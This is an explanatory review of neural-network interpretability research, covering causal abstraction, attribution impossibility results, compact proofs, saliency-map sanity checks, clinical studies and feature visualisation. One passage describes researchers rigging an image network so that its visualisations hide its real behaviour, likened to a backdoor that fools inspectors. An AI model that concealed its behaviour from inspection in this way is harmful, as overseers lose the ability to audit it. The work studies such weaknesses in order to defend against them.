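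These are toy networks, and nobody can enumerate every explanation of a large one. But in a bigger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) found a similar problem when it tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on adding three numbers. In the first four layers, the hypothesis that the model still held the numbers separately scored highly when tested with swaps. But the hypothesis that it had already added all three scored perfectly in every layer, including those four. The likely reason is that a swap that carries over all three numbers also carries over their total, whether or not the model has calculated it yet.

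Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, use different basic quantities but give the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network on familiar inputs could use any explanation that works, though this wouldn't make the network fully transparent.

### How freely researchers may translate

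Networks seldom keep each quantity in its own neuron. If the adding network's two neurons held x + y + 2z and z, neither would hold x + y, but subtracting twice the second from the first would give it. Researchers therefore convert the activations into new variables, make the swap there and convert back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) does this with a rotation of the activation space, which a computer can learn by trial and error. A rotation is linear, so each new variable is a weighted sum of activations.

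Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are. Every layer must also keep enough information to tell all inputs apart, and must have some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output. Finally, the network must have enough neurons, suitably ordered, to match the algorithm's steps.

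Roughly, the translation can do the computation itself. It can identify the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and insert activations that make the network give that answer. The theorem does not apply to the adding network with neurons P and Q, because P is the same for 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, but Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting its assumptions.

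The theorem shows that such a translation exists, but not that anyone would find it in practice, so the paper also reports experiments. These used the Pythia family of language models and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Flexible translations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the sentences used to fit the translation, so testing on new material is a useful safeguard.

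The usual remedy is to allow only linear translations. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, these came close to a perfect score only after full training, roughly tracking the model's ability to do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends such restrictions in principle, arguing that the claim that a system implements an algorithm only makes sense relative to a suitable class of translations. Its main example is a network that judges whether two pairs of objects share the same relation (both matching or both different). No set of individual neurons corresponded to the steps of the expected algorithm, but a simple rotation revealed them.

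This remedy makes the definition meaningful again by assuming that networks store the relevant quantities as weighted sums of activations. Many studies of arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall have found quantities stored this way, but they looked only for linear ones. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences use a non-linear code. As of August 2025, no non-linear causal variable was known in a large pretrained language model, which is encouraging but could also reflect where people have searched. Sutter and colleagues point out that testing the assumption with methods that depend on it is circular.

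Linear translations can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear translation can still combine this neuron with the direction in activation space that controls the verb. When the combined variable is swapped between "the man" and "the woman", the difference in gender shifts the activation along the verb's direction and changes "is" to "are". The test would then suggest that the model has a rule that women take plural verbs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found similar spurious features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using translations slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high score is necessary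 but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

Other work tries to make the test harder to fool. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning each variable of the algorithm its own separate part of the system and intervening on several variables at once, but acknowledges that contrived translations could still pass the test. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes choosing between explanations by how briefly they can describe the network part by part. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the more modest proposal of establishing when different methods should recover equivalent features, which would not settle whether those features are the true ones.

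Researchers don't always state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers on mechanistic interpretability, and none had a section on the assumptions its tests needed to support its conclusions. Two people checked 30 papers and found a similar pattern. Lin and Liu chose the first ten by hand, so the audit shows that the omission occurs in prominent kinds of work, but not exactly how common it is.

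### Attributions and nearby inputs

Attribution methods are meant to explain less than causal abstraction is. They divide the credit for one output among the inputs, and a saliency map displays these shares for an image. People often use the shares to predict what would happen if an input changed slightly, for example whether a higher income would help a mortgage applicant.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of these methods can't reliably answer such questions. The class consists of methods that meet two conditions. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, which might be the training data or an all-black image:

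φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Here f is the model, x is the input being explained and φⱼ is the share of the j-th part of x. Linearity requires that, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each part, each part's share is what it would be if its function were the whole model. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy both conditions.

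A model with a single input shows the difficulty. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the baseline is an income of 0. The applicant's income is 0.6. Completeness fixes the attribution as the score at 0.6 minus the score at 0. Here are four possible models, each made of straight-line segments:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.7 | Attribution | Effect of a small rise in income |
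|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Helps |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Hurts |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | None |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | Helps |

An applicant told that income contributed +0.6 can't tell whether earning more would help, hurt or make no difference. Model D scores this applicant and anyone with a similar income exactly as model A does, yet income's attribution under model D is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Adding inputs doesn't remove the problem, because if the lender's model also added points for age, linearity would leave income's attribution unchanged.

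The theorem covers any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near an input, such as "rising" and "falling". The rule's lowest success rate across rising models and its lowest across falling models add up to at most 1, the total that tossing a coin achieves. The theorem assumes that the possible models include simple shapes like those in the table, as they do for ordinary neural networks, and that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input.

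The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show whether the networks people train behave like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at averages too. For a family of very simple curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. The plain gradient, the slope of the output at the input, sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images. It is also provably reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input.

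Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times on altered inputs instead. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether it is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels, with no false alarms and at least a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method can answer a specific question about one picture but can't make a network transparent.

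### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

If a network has few enough possible inputs, anyone can prove how accurate it is by running it on all of them. Understanding the network should make it possible to prove nearly as much with less work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure of understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. By this measure, an explanation is better if it permits a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

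Gross and colleagues trained 151 small one-layer transformers, a simplified form of the design behind language models, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. By studying the weights, the researchers found that a network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention (the weighting a transformer applies to its inputs) as the number one below it, then copies the number with the most attention. Their proofs use this account to cover many inputs together, and assume the worst case wherever the account leaves something unexplained.

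| Method of proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the whole account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle method works because, if one of these networks is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Across 102 variants of the proofs, shorter proofs generally needed a more detailed explanation. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger when the network fitted the explanation more closely. The measure therefore penalises both vague and unfaithful explanations, and it covers inputs nobody has tested. But it also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick for combining error estimates, the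 last guarantee in the table falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, even though the network and its explanation are the same.

Even the 95.31% guarantee leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong. This would be a serious gap for someone worried about a hidden trigger.

The worst-case assumption weakens guarantees much more in larger networks. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of a network's matrices separately, each error was small, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the most damaging way, which made the guarantee worthless. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since obtained useful guarantees for networks trained on modular addition and related operations in group theory, but still write the proofs by hand. It proposes building the proofs from crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share features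 across layers, though this approach had not yet produced a complete proof. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, compact proofs can evaluate causal explanations found by any other method, but the networks involved so far are tiny compared with a commercial language model.

Researchers can already prove narrower things about real language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied whether the features found by sparse autoencoders and similar tools stay the same when the wording changes. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features related to disease, but replacing a word or two with synonyms made the strongest features concern workplace culture. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the 20 strongest features before and after replacing a single word had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 would mean no change. GPT-2's predicted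 next word also changed for 21% of such replacements, so the autoencoders aren't responsible for all the instability.

Ladner and Althoff then calculated a guaranteed upper limit on how much the autoencoder's reconstruction could differ from the model's activations when the wording changed. The limit rose in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer lowered it by about 90%, but even then there were only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they could prove would remain. They worked one layer at a time because their software can't yet handle a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which proves that attention mechanisms persist when the input changes slightly, reached four layers on an artificial transformer.

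Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace strict guarantees with estimates for typical cases. Simon and colleagues see deep learning theory as a whole also moving towards accurate predictions of average behaviour instead of worst-case limits. Such predictions could show whether networks trained in practice have thousands of rival explanations, or misleading attributions, as often as the toy examples do. They would be less useful against a backdoor, because a network that fails on one input in a billion still performs very well on average.

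## Experiments on visualisations of image networks

People who study the inside of an image network mostly use saliency maps and feature visualisations. A feature visualisation is an artificial image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some saliency methods can mislead in the worst case. Controlled experiments can show how well both kinds of image work on ordinary networks and for their intended users.

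### How saliency maps are made

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. For each pixel, a computer works out how quickly the network's score for a class, such as "dog", would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

gradient map = ∂S/∂x

Here S is the score and x is the image. The gradient describes only how the score responds to tiny changes in the image. If a photograph contains more than enough evidence of a dog, the score may have levelled off, and the gradient can be close to zero even for the pixels that made the score high.

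Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and brightening it gradually into the real photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). The values add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's, as completeness requires.

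The gradient and integrated gradients can disagree about the same image. In the three-neuron network, the output peaks when the total brightness of the two pixels is 1. If the pixels have brightness 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 1.3 and the output is 0.7. Brightening either pixel would lower the output, so the gradient is −1 for both. On the path from black, however, the gradient is +1 for the first 10/13 of the way and −1 for the remaining 3/13, which averages 7/13. Integrated gradients therefore gives the pixels +0.43 and +0.27, adding up to 0.7. The gradient map marks both pixels as evidence against the output, while the integrated gradients map marks both as evidence for it. Both maps are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change to the image and integrated gradients divides the total change in output from black between the pixels.

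Grad-CAM works on a deeper layer instead of on the pixels. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, which records how strongly the filter's pattern appears in each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aᵏ from the last such layer and weights each one by its average gradient:

αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over the grid

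Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one feature map responds to fur and has a value of 2 in the top left of the picture, while another responds to wheels and has a value of 3 in the bottom right. If the average gradients for "dog" are 0.5 for fur and −0.4 for wheels, the weighted sum is 1 in the top left and −1.2 in the bottom right. After ReLU, only the fur is highlighted. The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so the result looks like a soft blob over part of the image.

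Guided Backprop produces sharper pictures. It calculates the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map.

### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, then destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In the other they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images.

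The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Backprop also still highlighted most of a handwritten 0 for a network trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues argue by analogy that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations couldn't have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

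With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, but a correlation that took account of the signs of the values fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so even random gradients leave a trace of the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a classic edge detector, which involves no neural network, and its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A viewer who sees a dog's outline lit up may therefore conclude that the network has recognised the dog when the method has only traced edges.

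Several researchers have objected to the test. In *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the work, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives those pixels a value of exactly zero whatever the network does, so any two maps match across most of the image. Ignoring the signs of the values made the maps look even more similar. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the fully randomised network fell to zero. They tested only handwritten digits, and noted that their reply doesn't show the method to be trustworthy.

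In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object instead to the choice of images. They point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one could both reasonably produce maps of the digit. They built tasks in which the right answer depends on only one of two objects. In one, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided Backprop now passed, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network but both halves of the picture for a random one.

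Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the test's scoring because it rewards maps for changing when layers are randomised. They proved that a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible score on a common measure of similarity, so the test favours methods with noisy maps, such as the gradient. They also argue that a good map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, and it should stay dark on the map. When they blurred the regions that each method rated most important, Guided Backprop's ratings matched the effect on the network's output better than those of the gradient or integrated gradients.

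This argument about intact lower layers is weaker for a network whose weights are all random, and Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed there either. The objections therefore make the test a poor way to rank methods, but Yona and Greenfeld, and Binder and colleagues, all accept the basic requirement that a map should depend on the network it explains. Later work treats the test as a check on that requirement. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran it and found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to the weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as one diagnostic among several and reports that the method SplitLRP barely responded when the last three layers were randomised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass without helping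 with any practical task.

### Whether maps expose a network's mistakes

Some systems for reading X-rays display a saliency map beside each diagnosis, on the assumption that doctors will notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps contain the information doctors would need to do this. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, another American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Each network made 303,768 decisions.

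The networks needed a warning system because between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were wrong, depending on the site and the network. At the second American hospital, one network detected 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42.4% at the hospital where it was trained.

Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the weight-scrambling test but often highlighted the wrong place. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the better network and 38.1% for the other, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

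Chapagai and colleagues then scored each map by how far it concentrated on the chest. They divided the share of the map's total highlighting that lies within the chest by the share of the image that the chest takes up, so an evenly spread map scores 1. They tested this score by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct flag would outscore a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by guessing. At the training hospital, the result was 48.4% for one network and 52.4% for the other. Using the network's confidence instead, measured as the distance between its output and the cut-off for a diagnosis, gave 64.6% and 66.0%.

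The map score did better for one network in Vietnam, reaching 61.8%, compared with 68.5% for confidence. At the training hospital, after accounting for confidence, this network had been wrong slightly more often when its maps were more concentrated. An error detector tuned there therefore treated concentrated maps as a sign of error. The opposite was true in Vietnam, so the detector did worse there than one that ignored the map. Across all the sites, the results ruled out more than a negligible benefit from adding the map score to confidence.

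Some of the "wrong" flags at the training hospital may have been right, because software had extracted the labels from written reports. Label errors can't be the whole explanation, since the map score was also no better than chance at the second American hospital, where radiologists had agreed on the labels. A bigger limitation is that the score measures only whether the highlighting is on the chest, so it would miss a map that pointed to the wrong part of a lung, which a doctor might notice.

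### Clinicians shown a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians do notice. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

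Participants saw the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They saw six more with a model's predictions, which were systematically biased in three. Participants were randomly assigned to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with image explanations (226 people).

| Model | Explanations shown | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
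| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model reduced accuracy to about 62%, and adding explanations raised it only to about 64%. That improvement was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but it is very unlikely that the explanations fully restored the lost accuracy.

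The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the explanations openly showed the model relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a trade publication, that the team had expected participants to see that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it. The Hospitalist's article also notes that participants answered an online survey instead of treating patients, that they were younger than average, and that other kinds of clinician might have understood the explanations better.

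Experiments with accurate models also suggest that maps add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map made with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. The increase from adding the map was not significant, even though the surgeons saw it in the final round, after the most practice. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

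By contrast, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the benefit stated in its title, but its participants received only correct advice. Under those conditions, anything that makes people more willing to accept advice will improve their accuracy. The same willingness would make them less accurate when the advice is wrong, which is the situation Jabbour and colleagues created.

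Asking people for their opinions doesn't solve this problem. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand a decision and whether it made them trust the network's classification. High trust is only desirable if the classification is reliable. The clinicians working with the biased model would have done better if they had trusted it less. A warning might help more than a picture. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images of fictitious tissue samples with the help of a biased AI, and those who had been told about the risk of error adopted less of its bias.

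### How feature visualisations are made

A saliency map starts from a photograph that someone already has. Feature visualisation creates a new image to show what a neuron responds to in general. A computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction raises the neuron's activation. It looks for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. R might, for example, add up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which are large in static and small in most photographs. Many versions also shift and rotate the image slightly during the process, so that a pattern has to work in more than one exact position.

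Without the penalty, the result usually looks like noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a neuron gives each of them a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, in no visible pattern. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the neuron's input by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. A person would barely see the change, but it could easily outweigh the effect of a real object. The optimisation finds speckle like this because nothing in a(x) favours recognisable images.

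The penalty makes the pictures readable, but they then partly reflect the researchers' idea of a natural image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, raise the possibility that networks are sensitive to patterns people can't perceive, in which case the penalty would remove the patterns the picture ought to show.

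### Predicting a neuron's response

Borowski and colleagues measured how much people learn from the synthesised images. They used Inception V1, a well-studied image network also known as GoogLeNet, and the most popular visualisation method. A participant saw a set of images that strongly activated one of the network's feature maps and a set that activated it very weakly. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs, shown between the sets, would activate the feature map more.

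People chose correctly 82% of the time when the examples were synthesised images, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were ordinary photographs from a standard collection, selected because they strongly or weakly activated the same feature map. People were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline for the synthesised images.

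This experiment had ten participants, but a second one with 23 people confirmed the finding. Experts in image networks did no better than other people. Photographs still did better on feature maps that the method's inventors had picked as especially easy to interpret. The photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too, but that seems fair, since the networks are used on photographs.

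Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether later networks are easier to interpret. Larger networks might be, because they could devote separate neurons to things that a smaller one has to combine. The researchers ran the same task on 767 units from nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 online participants, of which 76,000 responses passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images.

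Larger networks and those trained on more data were no easier to interpret. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every network. None was easier than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and two of the newest designs were slightly harder. Photographs helped people more than synthesised images did for every network, including one trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to its input. That training did make the synthesised images more useful, as expected if the speckle problem is one reason they work less well.

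Even the 80% figure overstated how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs in the main task came from the extreme ends of a unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile, people with photographic examples did much worse and people with synthesised ones fell almost to chance. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so there was no sign that the units behaved in a different way on the less extreme photographs. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but had little idea how it responds to other images.

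The largest network in the comparison is small by current standards, so the result doesn't rule out improvement at a much greater scale. But *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports a similar lack of progress for saliency maps, judged by whether they fall on the right object. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested units one at a time, so their method would miss anything that a network stores across several neurons. They estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

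### Pictures unrelated to normal processing

A feature visualisation could look clear and still be wrong about how the network treats photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first showed that someone can cause this deliberately. They took a feather neuron and a doughnut neuron in Inception V1 and added a detector that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images with 99.49% accuracy. They then added a new neuron that copies the feather neuron when the detector classifies the input as a photograph, and the doughnut neuron otherwise. The new neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut, because the process starts from noise and the doughnut connection stays active throughout.

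Geirhos and colleagues extended the trick to the network's whole final layer and could make visualisations of its neurons show any picture they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same picture without affecting accuracy. The modified network is built much like one with a backdoor, except that inspecting it triggers the hidden behaviour. The researchers say such tampering may rarely be plausible, but it would matter to a regulator who had to rely on visualisations of a network supplied by somebody with something to hide.

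They next looked for a similar problem in a network that nobody had tampered with. Each neuron in Inception V1's final layer stands for a known class, so a good visualisation of the "cat" neuron should activate many of the same earlier neurons as photographs of cats. For every layer, they measured how similar the activations for visualisations were to those for photographs of the same class, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for a synthesised cat were about as similar to those for photographs of cats as the activations for photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

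Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat has different textures from a photograph of one. But the mismatch continued into layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects. The visualisation activates the cat neuron, but largely through a different path in the network than a photograph of a cat does. The experiment covers one visualisation method and the final layer of one network, so it doesn't show that visualisations of neurons in the middle layers fail in the same way.

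Finally, they proved that no amount of refinement can make such pictures reliable for every network. They assumed an ideal case in which feature visualisation finds the images that activate a neuron most and least, along with the exact activation for each. The viewer then has to predict the neuron's activation for some other image. A viewer who always guesses halfway between the highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. They showed that no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, even if the viewer knows that the function is a neural network trained in the usual way.

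Suppose a neuron sees a single pixel, and its activation is 0 for black and 1 for white. It might stay near 0 until the pixel is almost white, or jump to nearly 1 as soon as the pixel is no longer quite black. The images that activate the neuron most and least are the same in both cases, but a mid-grey pixel gives almost 0 in one and almost 1 in the other. A viewer therefore can't tell from these images whether grey's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

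The viewer can do better with strong extra knowledge, such as a small known limit on how fast the activation can change. Like the theorem about attributions, this one concerns guarantees and doesn't establish how often trained neurons behave this way. The participants who scored 82% with synthesised images did learn something from them. But when Zimmermann and colleagues tested people with such images, they scored close to chance on slightly less extreme photographs. This suggests that the difference between how a neuron behaves at its peak and how it behaves elsewhere is a practical problem as well as a mathematical one.

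### Using pictures as evidence

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a theory about it, and the experiments support the same rule for saliency maps. When a map prompts an engineer to crop the angler's fingers out of a fish photograph, the evidence comes from running the network on the cropped photograph, and it would be just as good if the engineer had guessed what to crop. The clinicians couldn't alter the X-ray and run the model again, so they had to accept the map without testing it.

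Neither kind of picture brings a network close to full transparency. A saliency map describes an input that somebody has already chosen, and a feature visualisation shows what activates one neuron most strongly. A picture might still help an engineer find a hidden fault, and researchers can test whether it does by planting one.

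## Case studies of learned features and circuits in language models

Visualising neurons one at a time works best if each neuron stands for one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so knowing only that it is active doesn't tell you which of the four is present. Many researchers have therefore turned to features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations.

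### Five features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping features that rarely occur together.

A hypothetical network has only two neurons to represent five features of a text: Korean, DNA sequences, web requests, citations and legal language. Each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others. The two activations, which for simplicity can be negative, are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 on this plane, and the five arrows are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, in the order listed. Korean adds 1 to the first neuron's activation and nothing to the second's. DNA adds 0.31 to the first and 0.95 to the second. Both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to several features.

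To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the feature's matching coordinate and adds the products. It then subtracts 0.31, the overlap between neighbouring arrows, and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Text contains | Korean | DNA | Web requests | Citations | Legal language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Korean and DNA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
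| Korean and web requests | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is wrong because Korean and web requests together look like a faint trace of DNA. Five of the ten pairs fail this way, but each pair turns up in only about one text in 10,000, so the network makes this kind of mistake on about one text in 2,000. If it gave each neuron a single feature instead, it could not represent the other three, and about 3% of texts contain at least one of those. Overlapping features therefore causes fewer errors as long as the features are rare.

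### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study a real network see only its activations and have to work out the arrows. Bricken and colleagues did this by training a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature in its dictionary is present in the activations x, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f lists the features' strengths, x̂ is the reconstruction, Wₑ and W_d are weights, and bₑ and b_d are biases. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

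‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight.

In the two-neuron example, a text with only Korean in it produces the activations (1, 0). The autoencoder could rebuild them perfectly with a strength of 1 for Korean, or with strengths of 1.62 each for DNA and legal language, whose arrows lie on either side of Korean's. The penalty is λ for the first description and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is correct. But training can also favour a wrong description. If a text contains both Korean and web requests, the correct description has a penalty of 2λ, while DNA at a strength of 0.62 gives the same activations with a penalty of 0.62λ. The method relies on the correct description having the lowest penalty.

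Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using eight billion sets of activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They argued that several features had specific causal effects and corresponded to no single neuron, and that people could interpret the typical feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mention DNA sequences and legal terminology among the features that early studies found in small models. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is really made of features or features are just a convenient description. They also looked for a metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory.

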